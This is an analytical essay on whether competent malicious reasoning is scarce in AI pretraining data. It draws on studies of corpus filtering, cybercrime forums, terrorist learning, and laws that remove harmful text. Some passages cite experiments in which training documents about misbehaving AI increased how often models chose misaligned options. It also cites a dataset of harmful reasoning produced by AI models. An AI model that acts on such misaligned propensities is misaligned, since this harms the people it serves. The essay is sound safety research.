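# Is Competent Malicious Reasoning Underrepresented in Pretraining Corpora?

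## What is competent malicious reasoning, and what would it mean for it to be underrepresented?

One hypothesis is that competent malicious reasoning is underrepresented in pretraining corpora, the text from which AI language models learn. The rough argument is that people who are good at doing harm seldom write down how they think, little of what they do write stays online, and developers filter out part of the rest. A model would then read much skilled reasoning towards harmless ends and very little towards harmful ones. The hypothesis matters for safety because training text affects both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, for instance, relies partly on the idea that human text gives models mostly benign habits of reasoning.

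### From web page to base model

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, mostly web pages, on which a developer first trains a language model. In this stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a document. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "base model" for a model that has gone through only this stage. A base model will answer a question if an answer is the likely continuation of the document, and it will continue a forum quarrel for the same reason. Developers turn it into an assistant in post-training by adjusting it towards the responses they prefer.

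Text reaches the corpus in four stages: someone writes it, a crawler copies it from the web, filters discard most of it, and the developer mixes what remains in chosen proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the stages after writing in unusual detail, since the team released the data along with the models. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted these by topic and quality, and the team sampled some groups far more heavily than others, greatly increasing the share of science and software. In one illustrated case, they dropped the worst 40% of a topic and included the best 5% seven times.

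Some developers also screen for harm directly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a separate classifier for content that the developer's policy prohibits. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys 55 papers and sorts such filters into eight strategies.

The mix of pretraining text matters because, as Marks and colleagues point out, predicting text well takes more than imitating its style. To continue a worked multiplication correctly, a model needs a method for multiplying. To continue a story about a man who gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, it needs to infer something about what he wants and what he is hiding. The proportions also matter. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixes and used the results to pick a mix for larger ones. Average performance rose, and only 13 of 54 test tasks got worse. The procedure picked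 a different mix when they changed the tests to favour mathematics or code.

That is evidence about capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests propensity, meaning what a model tends to do unprompted, in a controlled experiment. It compares several models of 6.9 billion parameters whose pretraining text differed only in what it said about AI systems. Each model was given dilemmas with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, at about 1% of the corpus, cut that to 9%. Adding a similar amount about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%, but the increase disappeared on questions that the added documents did not cover. After identical post-training, the model with the well-behaved examples still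 chose the misaligned option much less often than the ordinary one (9% against 34% under one system prompt). A small part of a corpus can therefore change a model's propensity substantially, but the experiment varied how documents portrayed AI, not how skilled the wrongdoing in them was.

### Aim, skill and visible reasoning

Competent malicious reasoning is text that works out how to achieve a goal that wrongfully harms others, from the standpoint of someone who wants to achieve it. To qualify, the text must show the steps of the reasoning, and the reasoning must be good enough that an informed reader would expect it to work.

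Take a village vegetable show, and a competitor who means to win by ruining a rival's marrow. In a diary the competitor considers when the rival will be away, whom people would suspect and what the judges would notice, drops one plan because of a flaw, and settles on a better one. The stakes are silly but the diary passes all three tests. Several other documents from the same village do not:

- A letter that calls the marrow a disgrace, and its grower another, is hostile. It contains no plan. This is offensive language.
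- A card with the steps for making a fake first-prize rosette out of ribbon and cardboard would help a cheat, but nobody on the card weighs a means against an end. A bare recipe is information, and the reasoning that produced it has gone.
- The local paper's report that someone damaged a marrow overnight describes the harm from outside.
- The show secretary's memo on how a cheat might get into the tent, and which lock would stop one, is skilled and explicit. It may even match the diary step for step. Its aim is the opposite.

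The memo and the diary both contain adversarial reasoning, which is skilled reasoning about how to defeat, deceive or break something, whatever the purpose. Much of the dispute over the hypothesis is about how much their difference in aim affects what a model learns from them.

A crime novelist who gives a villain a clever and complete plan is writing from the standpoint of someone who wants the harm, so the passage can qualify as competent malicious reasoning even though the novelist is blameless. A chess player's plot to win a queen does not qualify, because losing a queen wrongs nobody. Skill comes in degrees, so anyone who counts such texts has to set a threshold for competence and use the same one for benign writing.

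Most text of any kind, malicious or benign, does not show the reasoning behind it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process that the writer mostly leaves out. They had one model add plausible missing thoughts to mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on the result. It scored 25.4% on a mathematics test, against 5.7% for the same model trained on the raw pages. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that no amount of finished text can make up for the missing process, because finished text does not record it. The mathematics result suggests that a model can reconstruct at least some of it. Either way, the fair comparison is between the records of malicious and benign reasoning, both of which are incomplete.

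### Three readings of "underrepresented"

"Underrepresented" always means rarer than something else, and the hypothesis changes with the something.

(a) "Underrepresented" could mean that skilled malicious reasoning makes up a tiny part of the whole corpus. This is very likely true but not very informative, since the same is true of skilled reasoning about beekeeping.

(b) A skill gap would mean that a smaller share of malicious text than of benign text shows skill. If so, the training data would include plenty of wrongdoers but few who are good at it, and a model might learn to associate malice with clumsiness.

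(c) Recording gap: the corpus contains less skilled malicious reasoning than its frequency in life would predict.

The recording gap is a special case of what Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called "reporting bias", the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. People leave out what their readers already know and dwell on what is unusual or important. For crime, this bias counts against the hypothesis, because harmful acts get far more coverage than their frequency warrants. But the hypothesis can still be true, because a murder may produce a thousand news stories without any written record of the murderer's planning.

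It is less clear whether such a gap leaves a model weak. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied image captions, which rarely state how objects are positioned relative to each other or how many there are. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection, express a spatial relation. Open-source models trained on such data scored on average 54 points below people on four kinds of reasoning that captions tend to omit, and more data and larger models did not bring them up to human level. By contrast, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested language models on the typical colours of objects, which people also seldom state, and concluded that very large models overcome some forms of reporting bias.

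Kamath and colleagues' explanation would fit both results. Colours are easy to combine with new objects, because black shoes and a black horse are black in much the same way, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". If that is right, and if malicious reasoning resembles colour in this respect, a model that knows how to plan and what spite is may be able to combine the two without having seen many examples of them together.

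### A selection model

A little arithmetic keeps the readings apart. Call each occasion on which someone reasons towards an end an episode. The share of the corpus that a given kind of reasoning takes up is then proportional to

episodes × chance of being written down × chance of surviving online × chance of passing the filters

where each chance applies only to text that made it through the stage before. If the developer repeats favoured documents, as Ettinger and colleagues did, the last factor becomes an expected number of copies and can be more than one.

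All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people reason towards malicious ends 10,000 times and towards benign ends 1,000,000 times, and 10% of the episodes in each group are skilled. Skilled reasoners write down 0.1% of their malicious episodes and 5% of their benign ones. Unskilled reasoners write down 1% of their episodes in both groups. All the text survives and passes the filters.

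The 1,000 skilled malicious episodes leave one text, and the 9,000 unskilled ones leave 90. On the benign side, 100,000 skilled episodes leave 5,000 texts and 900,000 unskilled ones leave 9,000. Skilled work therefore makes up 1 in 91 malicious texts (1.1%) and 5,000 in 14,000 benign texts (36%), though it made up 10% of episodes in both groups. There is also a recording gap, since skilled malicious reasoning was about 1 in 1,000 episodes but is about 1 in 14,000 texts.

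The result depends heavily on the 5% recording rate for benign experts, and the true rate may be lower. The table lowers that rate and holds everything else fixed.

| Skilled benign episodes written down | Skilled share of benign text | Skilled share of malicious text | Skilled malicious share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 1.1% | 1 in 14,091 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% | 1 in 10,091 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1 in 9,191 |

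In the bottom row the skill gap disappears. Skilled malicious text is still very rare, and the corpus still understates how often such reasoning happens by a factor of about nine, but it now understates skilled benign reasoning by exactly the same factor. Showing a skill gap therefore requires evidence that criminals disclose less of their reasoning than other experts do, not just that they disclose little.

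Other experts do leave out a lot, even when they are trying to teach. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* estimates that medical experts omit about 70% of the critical decisions when they explain a procedure to beginners. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) attributes such gaps to knowledge that has become automatic. This tacit knowledge comes with practice and is hard to put into words, and there is no obvious reason why a fraudster should have less of it than a surgeon. If it cuts the recording rate of both skilled groups by 70%, skilled work falls to 14% of benign text and 0.3% of malicious text, and the relative gap does not shrink.

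Within malicious text, the ratio of skilled to unskilled texts equals the real-world ratio of skilled to unskilled reasoning multiplied by the ratio of their chances at each stage. In the original example, that is 1/9 × 0.1/1, or 1 to 90. For benign text it is 1/9 × 5/1, or 5 to 9, which is 50 times higher. Silencing malicious and benign experts equally does not change this factor of 50. Neither does a web host that deletes nine in ten malicious pages regardless of skill, because malicious text becomes scarcer but the skilled fraction of it stays at 1.1%. A law, platform rule or filter changes the skill gap only if it shifts the ratio of skilled to unskilled text by a different factor for malicious text than for benign text.

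The model leaves out machine-written text, which is growing in volume. In the later, smaller stage of Olmo 3's base training, synthetic reasoning traces made up about 8% of the mix, with several of the sets devoted to mathematics or code. Developers are generating the visible reasoning that benign experts left out. This could widen a skill gap even if criminals become no more discreet.

It also treats episodes as if they arrived one by one, but in real corpora many can come from the same source. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) notes that documents from an infamous corporate fraud case make up about 0.16% of the Pile, an open training corpus, which is a lot of text from one set of wrongdoers. The percentage doesn't show how much of that text is skilled reasoning towards the fraud and how much is ordinary office business.

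### The missing measurement

Searches of preprints and the wider web, last repeated in December 2026, turned up no study that directly measures the skill gap or the recording gap. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) has the nearest corpus count. It sorts web pages into safe, topical (discussing a harm) and toxic (promoting or assisting it), and puts the toxic share at 2.1% to 4.1%. Its labels track intent and severity, so a detailed guide to financial fraud and a racist rant both count as toxic, and a corpus full of rants could have the same toxic share as one full of competent guides.

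*HarmThoughts* (2026) comes closer to measuring malicious reasoning, since it labels harmful reasoning sentence by sentence. But its 2,017 harmful or partly harmful traces all come from four open-weight reasoning models answering harmful prompts, so they provide no evidence about how often people write this kind of reasoning. A direct measurement would require rating random samples of malicious and benign pages for skill and visible reasoning, using the same standard for both. That would measure the skill gap for one corpus. The recording gap is harder to measure because it also requires an estimate of how often people reason skilfully towards harm without leaving any text.

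## Who writes down skilled harmful reasoning, and who has reason not to?

Skilled offenders have several reasons to keep quiet. Writing creates evidence, and a method that many people know soon stops working or attracts competitors. Offenders also cheat and inform on one another, and much of the craft passes from person to person, so nobody needs to write it down. But in the selection model, these reasons produce a skill gap only if they silence skilled offenders more than clumsy ones, and only if that difference is larger than the equivalent difference in lawful work. Fear of the police should keep all offenders quiet, though competent ones are probably better at acting on it.

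### Why skilled offenders leave open markets

There is also an economic reason not to write, and it applies mainly to the skilled. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio studied the open chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers, passwords and fraud kits, and asked why anyone would sell for 50 cents something supposedly worth $2,000. They concluded that the channels were a market for lemons, the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't.

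In a simple version of Akerlof's argument, quality q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above q, and a buyer who could see an item's quality would pay up to 1.5q, so every item has a willing buyer. But buyers can't see quality and have to offer a single price, p. Only items of quality below p come to market, their average quality is p/2, and a buyer who works this out will pay no more than 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than p at any price, so nothing sells.

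In the criminal version, some sellers, known as rippers, take the money and deliver nothing, and the buyer can hardly complain to a court. In Herley and Florêncio's example, a genuine card number earns its buyer $35, the price is $3.50, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If a fraction r of the numbers comes from rippers, then 35 × (1 − r) = 7, so r is 80%, and rippers receive 80% of what buyers spend. Anyone with a skill worth paying for does better to find a few reliable partners and keep dealing with them. Herley and Florêncio infer that there are two tiers, one of gangs that deal among themselves and the other an open market where cheats prey on newcomers and on people who can't turn their stolen goods into money.

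The 80% comes from assumed prices and margins. None of the market studies that Herley and Florêncio drew on had observed a completed sale, and the chat channels had only crude ways to track a seller's reputation. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, note that cybercrime forums have reputation scores and feedback systems, which reduce the risk of fraud. According to *Under the Underground* (2018), early research on such forums found criminals with specialised skills cooperating and trading there, so skilled offenders don't avoid forums altogether.

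Skilled criminals do seem to prefer markets that restrict entry. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) compares the prices of hacking tools mentioned in CrimeBB, a research archive of posts from cybercrime forums, with exploit prices in a Russian market that admits members only with an administrator's approval. The median price was $100 in CrimeBB and $2,000 in the Russian market. Forum members tended to offer repackaged versions of existing exploits. The two markets may differ in other ways, but the price gap is what we would expect if skilled sellers favored closed markets.

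Secret methods can also be sold. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a more recent study of CrimeBB, found that members sell scripts and methods that still work and give them away once they have become less effective. The free material is therefore mostly out of date. This is a serious drawback for a would-be criminal, but it may hardly matter for a language model, since an outdated plan can still show good reasoning. The bigger limitation is that most scripts only list steps.

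### What forum members write

Many people still discuss crime in public. Hoheisel and colleagues used a leaked copy of the forum nulled.io, with 3.5 million posts by nearly 300,000 users from 2015 and 2016, and had a language model sort about 121,000 opening posts by how openly they disclosed crime. The model classed 26% as explicit and 41% as grey, meaning their legality depended on context. Of the users who started threads, 37.5% disclosed something criminal at least once. The labels matched human judgement on 83% of a small test set, but they don't measure skill. One of the paper's examples of explicit disclosure is a post by someone who has obtained the source code of a malicious program and wants help compiling it.

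Some of the more careful talk probably happened in private. Users who wrote more grey posts were more likely to have sent private messages, and this link was stronger than the one for openly criminal posts. Hoheisel and colleagues suggest that people may hint in public to attract customers while keeping deniability. That is plausible, but their examples of grey posts include offers to trade video game accounts, and people who trade anything have reason to message each other. *Entanglement* (2022) describes a clearer case of discretion, in which three people with ties to cybercrime used a public internet marketing forum for their business and none of the comments studied hinted at the criminal side.

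Hughes and colleagues come closer to assessing skill. They collected 97,895 CrimeBB threads related to AI, started between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. Most members relied on ready-made tools. People who could already program found AI coding assistants useful, largely for routine software work, while beginners got little from them. They found no credible account of a member using a language model to find a new vulnerability. A second sample, running to July 2026, showed much wider use of coding assistants, along with many complaints from beginners who got nothing useful from them.

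Hughes and colleagues concede that impressive posts may be absent because the most effective users have reason not to post. But they argue that a proven method would bring its owner prestige and customers, so if such methods were common, more evidence of them would have surfaced. This is a good argument about people who sell tools or want admirers, but a weaker one about someone who makes a living from a method and needs neither customers nor admirers. One forum member in their data made the same point about people earning money from fake online models, saying that the few who succeed would never want to draw attention to their work, while some of the mediocre become gurus.

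The forums also reflect a division of labour. *The Professionalization of the Hacker Industry* (2022) describes a small group of technical innovators, another group who turn inventions into easy-to-use products, and users who may have few or no technical skills. Activity is also concentrated. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) reports that ten people carried out 30% of recorded website defacements over six months, although defacement is a low-level offence and the most active defacers may not be the most skilled. If thousands of customers rely on one toolmaker, they can fill a forum with questions and complaints without recording any of the reasoning behind the tool.

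### Manuals and practice among militants

Terrorism is a useful comparison because people have made an effort to publish instructions for it. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, challenged the common belief that such material lets militants train without camps or experience. Kenney bases this argument on the difference between the Greek terms *techne* and *mētis*. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that a writer can set out in explicit steps that work anywhere. *Mētis* is practical know-how that people acquire through repeated practice and that varies from place to place.

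The distinction draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, which Kenney describes in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). Kenney interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees and members of the British network al-Muhajiroun, as well as dozens of police and intelligence officials. He also used court documents, news reports and earlier studies.

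In several cases, experience gained in one setting did not help in another. Two of the men first chosen as pilots for the September 11 attacks had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled even to rent a flat in California. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years. The London bombers of 2005 had grown up in the country they attacked. Some of the Madrid plotters of 2004 had long experience of drug trafficking, which did give them useful contacts. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were much better educated than the 2005 London bombers but much less competent at bombing. In an interview summarised in the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), Kenney rejects the image of the sophisticated "superterrorist".

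Manuals were a poor substitute for training because they could pass on techne, or technical knowledge, but very little mētis, the skill that comes from experience. Readers still had to practise, and practice attracts attention. Some trainers let their students fire weapons or set off explosives only on the last day, which helped to keep the training secret but left the students with almost no experience. Learning also depended on other people. Kenney (2020), in *A Community of True Believers*, later analysed al-Muhajiroun as a "community of practice", a group whose members learn by taking part. Hughes and colleagues describe hackers in much the same way, and say that friendships matter to them as much as information.

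Kenney's evidence is a small number of well-known plots explained after the event. It includes no matched group of people who had only manuals, and the plotters differed in much besides their training. The mechanism is believable, but surgeons have mētis too, and their employers may pay a researcher to interview them and extract the steps they forgot to mention, as in the medical studies of cognitive task analysis. Investigators sometimes do this with an offender, but they have little reason to publish the result in full.

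Learning online has become common among terrorists. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Gill, Corner and colleagues compiled public records on 223 people who had been convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom or had died carrying out an attack there. Of these, 54% had learned something online about what they intended to do, and from 2012 onwards the share was 76%. One in ten had used the internet to overcome a specific obstacle in planning an attack. Plotters who chose bombs or government targets were more likely than others to have learned online, presumably because they had more to find out.

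The odds of having met like-minded people in person were about four times as high for those who learned online as for those who didn't, so reading mostly accompanied personal contact and the finding doesn't refute Kenney. The paper is unclear about who was more likely to learn online, since its summary says members of cells and its results say lone actors. In a reply, *Same Kind of Different*, Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017) ask whether crude searches that leave someone more confused should count as learning. They add that when one member of a cell downloads a document and passes it round by hand, the others leave no trace of having used the internet.

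The figures on writing are more relevant to a training corpus. Of the offenders Gill and colleagues studied, only 15% spread propaganda online, usually other people's, and 29% communicated with other radicals there, half of them by email. A few tried to publish manuals, and at least one exchange went into technical detail. Many offenders can read the same few documents, so demand for harmful text is weak evidence of how much exists or who wrote it.

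Militants had good reason to be wary of writing more. Ramsay (2016), in *‘Terrorist’ Use of the Internet*, collects evidence that they regarded the internet as hostile territory. The instructions they found there were often unreliable. Saudi intelligence and the CIA had jointly created what was possibly al-Qaeda's most trusted forum in 2009. Jihadists advising each other on online safety at first warned against plotting on the internet, and later against publishing anything that might openly break laws on extremist speech.

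### Objections to the asymmetry

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who got caught or chose to post, and both groups probably overrepresent unskilled offenders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one offender in ten is skilled and the police catch half of the unskilled and a tenth of the skilled. Out of 1,000 offenders, they would catch 450 unskilled and 10 skilled. A study of the people caught would then find that about 2% were skilled, when the true figure is 10%.

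This problem applies fully to Gill and colleagues' data, which include only people who were convicted or died. Forum studies avoid it but have a similar one, and Hughes and colleagues deliberately leave out organised crime groups and states, where one would expect much of the skill to be. Herley and Florêncio mention a single gang that other researchers credited with about half of all phishing attacks. A group like that can do a great deal of damage without advertising in an open channel.

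The bias weakens the claim that competent offenders are rare much more than the claim that they are silent. An offender whom researchers can't find through a conviction or a post has probably left little text for a web crawler to collect.

A second objection is that some skilled offenders do write. Kevin Mitnick, who spent about five years in custody for computer crimes, published a memoir in 2011 that explains how he deceived people into giving him access. Leaks are a larger source, because people who commit crimes in teams write to one another constantly to coordinate. Internal chats of the ransomware group Conti appeared online in 2022, and those of another group, Black Basta, in 2025. The nulled.io leak included some 400,000 private messages.

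So skilled offenders seldom publish, but they write more often, and a leak can make years of their private writing public at once. In the invented example for the selection model, skilled malicious reasoning left a single text, and one good leak would add many more. The chats may contain little reasoning, though. Hughes and colleagues argue that success in high-volume cybercrime depends more on logistics and administration than on technical skill, which suggests that a gang's messages will include a lot of routine administration. Colleagues who share a context also tend to leave out their reasons. Memoirs explain more, but offenders usually write them after the methods have aged and the legal danger has passed, and they want the story to sell.

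Lawful experts also hide what they know, which is the most awkward objection to the claim of a relative gap. Companies guard trade secrets, and a trader with a profitable strategy has the same motive for silence as a fraudster with a profitable trick. If all lawful expertise were like trading, the gap might disappear, as it does in the bottom row of the earlier table. But much lawful expertise is rewarded when shared. Academics need publications to get jobs, inventors have to disclose an invention to patent it, and programmers answer strangers' questions under their own names partly because employers may notice. Offenders can win admirers and customers by posting on forums under a pseudonym, but these rewards are weaker because they can't safely put the pseudonym on a CV.

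The asymmetry therefore seems likely to hold when skilled harmful reasoning is compared with lawful expertise as a whole, but it may be small or absent when the comparison is with secretive and competitive lawful work.

### Silent or rare?

Skilled malicious text could also be scarce simply because skilled malice is rare in life. The corpus alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the invented example's ratio of one skilled malicious text to 90 unskilled ones would also result if both groups recorded their episodes at the same rate and unskilled episodes were 90 times as common.

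Some independent evidence suggests that malicious skill is rare. Hughes and colleagues describe an underground economy with no outside investment, little protection for new ideas, and a lawful technology industry that hires away talent. New kinds of vulnerability rarely originate there and come mostly from academics, security companies and governments. Kenney's account implies that policing keeps militants from becoming skilled, because it makes practice dangerous.

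But a few skilled offenders can still do a lot of reasoning. The selection model counts episodes of reasoning, and a small gang that runs fraud every working day plans far more often than a thousand forum members who try it once and give up. Rarity therefore explains the scarcity of skilled reasoning better for terrorism, where many plots visibly fail and those involved get few attempts, than for cybercrime, where competent groups keep succeeding and little of their thinking becomes public.

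There is no reliable estimate of either effect. A model trained on the corpus may learn to expect clumsy wrongdoers. That expectation is accurate if skilled malice is rare, but the model will underestimate skilled offenders if they are fairly common and seldom write down their reasoning.

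## What do laws, publishers and platforms keep off the open web?

Text that offenders write can disappear before a crawler copies it, or sit where crawlers don't reach. Under the selection model, these losses widen the skill gap only if they affect skilled malicious text most. Some laws against harmful text restrict material useful to offenders but not ranting, while others mostly remove propaganda, which could leave the surviving malicious text slightly more skilled on average.

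### Laws against useful information

Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since April 2019, viewing such information online has also been an offence. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The House of Lords held that prosecutors don't have to show a terrorist purpose, according to Inner Temple Library's summary of the ruling, *Regina v G* (2009). But the defendant must know the nature of the information, if not every detail, according to a 2010 Court of Appeal judgment published by The National Archives. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act's examples are journalism, academic research, and having no reason to believe that the document contained such information.

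The Court of Appeal had already limited the offence in a case partly about a copy of an al-Qaeda training manual. New Law Journal's *R v K* (2008) reports that the court held that section 58 covers only documents likely to give practical assistance, not those that simply encourage terrorism. This test does not distinguish between a list of steps and the thinking behind them, so a carefully reasoned plan could also qualify. Section 58 could therefore widen the skill gap, because it covers only plans that are likely to be useful.

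Its effect on a web corpus is probably small, though, because it punishes only people within reach of the British courts and doesn't require any website to delete anything. The excuse of having no reason to believe would seem to cover a developer who holds billions of unread pages. That excuse is weaker once the developer's classifier has flagged a page, which may be a reason to delete whatever the classifier flags.

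The American equivalent depends on what the person sharing the information intends or knows. Subsection 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code covers information about building or using explosives and certain other weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that teaching or distributing this information is a crime only if the person intends it to help with a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient plans one. A chemistry teacher without that intent or knowledge commits no offence, and so needs no special exemption. The same manual can also be legal on one site and illegal on another, if only the second site's poster has that intent or knowledge.

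The subsection names only instructions for making and using weapons. In an abridged version of its report, the Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might also include advice on where to get ingredients or how to escape afterwards. Even then, the law would cover little of the reasoning behind a plot. It took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about free speech. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Justice Department report helped it pass by finding that terrorists' "cookbooks" were readily available online. There seem to be few prosecutions. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 842* shows 12 convictions in fiscal 2026, apparently for all of section 842, which also covers dealing in explosives without a licence.

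### Removal from platforms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) requires companies that host text and other material to delete terrorist content, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving a removal order from a national authority. It defines terrorist content as material that incites or threatens terrorist offences, gives instructions for committing them, or solicits people to commit them or to join in a terrorist group's activities. Material published for education, journalism, art, research or the prevention of terrorism is exempt, and officials must assess whether that is its true purpose.

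The regulation's clause on instruction covers weapons and "other specific methods or techniques", and the preamble adds the selection of targets. The regulation can therefore apply to some reasoning, at least when the writer is teaching would-be attackers. A plotter's public diary that works out a plan without instructing anybody fits the definition less clearly, although it might count as a threat.

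Incitement takes no skill and is probably much more common than competent instruction. In an invented example, a platform holds 10 skilled malicious texts and 900 unskilled ones. If a rule against incitement removes a tenth of the skilled texts and half of the unskilled ones, 9 and 450 remain, and the skilled share rises from 1.1% to 2.0%. A rule against useful material, such as section 58, might instead remove half of the skilled texts and a twentieth of the unskilled ones, leaving 5 and 855 and lowering the skilled share to 0.6%. A large volume of removals is therefore not in itself evidence of a skill gap.

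EU countries flag terrorist content to hosts far more often through referrals than through formal removal orders. According to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), they issued just over 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026 and sent almost 190,000 referrals, or about 56 for every order. A referral points out material to a host, which then decides whether it breaks the site's own rules. The figures come from a European Commission evaluation, which also found that, as of April 2025, hosts had taken the content down in 92% of cases after an order.

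Fewer removal orders don't necessarily mean fewer removals. German police issued 245 removal orders for terrorist content in 2025, down from 482 in 2024. *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), from Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that monitors compliance, attributes the fall to hosts increasingly removing material after a referral, before any order was necessary. Hosts failed to carry out only 0.8% of the 2025 orders, or two, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*. Irish police issued one order in the whole year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

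Hosts publish their own counts of removals. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists 3 accounts and 12 posts removed after orders in 2025, so an account counts once however many posts it holds. *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, an independent dataset of these reports, warns that publishers count differently and that their figures aren't comparable. A more serious problem here is that removal counts don't show how much similar material stayed up, how much of the deleted material reappeared elsewhere, or whether any of it was competent.

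X withholds the content only within the EU, so a crawler in another region could still collect it if the site allowed crawlers. Common Crawl also keeps its old crawls, so a page it copied in 2019 stays in the archive even if the host deleted the original in 2020. A one-hour rule therefore works best on material that an authority finds quickly, and much less well on an obscure page that has been online for years.

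Enforcement also varies by group. The EU's rights agency, FRA, finds that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. Movements that moderators watch less closely could therefore account for a larger share of the malicious text in a corpus than of all the malicious text people write.

### Secrecy in nuclear and biological research

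US nuclear secrecy law, as written, is much broader. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. Lawyers have read "all data" to mean that such information is "born classified", even if nobody in government created it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data*. The main exception is data that the government has declassified. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires officials to keep reviewing the category and to release whatever they can publish without undue risk. A text on classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes this act and its 1946 predecessor as the only US statutes to have set up a programme for restricting information.

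The definition covers reasoning as well as instructions, whatever the writer's purpose. But most people skilled in weapons design work for governments, so the law mainly stops lawful experts from publishing. The open web has little skilled writing about bomb design, whether lawful or malicious, which is a reason to expect a smaller skill gap here than in fraud. Some secret information has also become public. In 1979 the US government won a temporary court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

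Biology has relied more on persuasion, and the best-known test of that approach involved H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had separately produced forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but had no power to compel the journals, recommended that both publish the general conclusions and leave out details that would let someone repeat the work.

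The plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists who needed them, but nobody had a workable way to decide who they were. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts, which made some of the risks clearer, and concluded that they didn't appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

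The most famous attempt at restraint delayed two papers by a few months and removed none of the material the board had first wanted cut. It may have discouraged other scientists from submitting similar work, but that would be hard to detect. The proposed cuts were to methods, and neither paper contained any reasoning towards a harmful end. Even a successful redaction would therefore have kept skilled benign text off the web without reducing the amount of malicious text.

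Recent proposals would restrict some data before it is published. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on some biological data at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The higher levels run from general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms to data on variants with pandemic potential that are more dangerous than the known forms. Approved researchers could still work with sensitive data, in some cases only inside a secure computing system that prevents them from copying it out. The restrictions would apply to newly created data and would lapse for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

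The evidence for the scheme comes from specialised models trained on biological sequences. When developers left certain viral data out of the training sets of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Further training of Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses restored some of the ability. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they based their levels on the assumption that a model's abilities closely match its training data. Some models already predict how well a virus will fare from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If that approach generalises, the levels will need revising.

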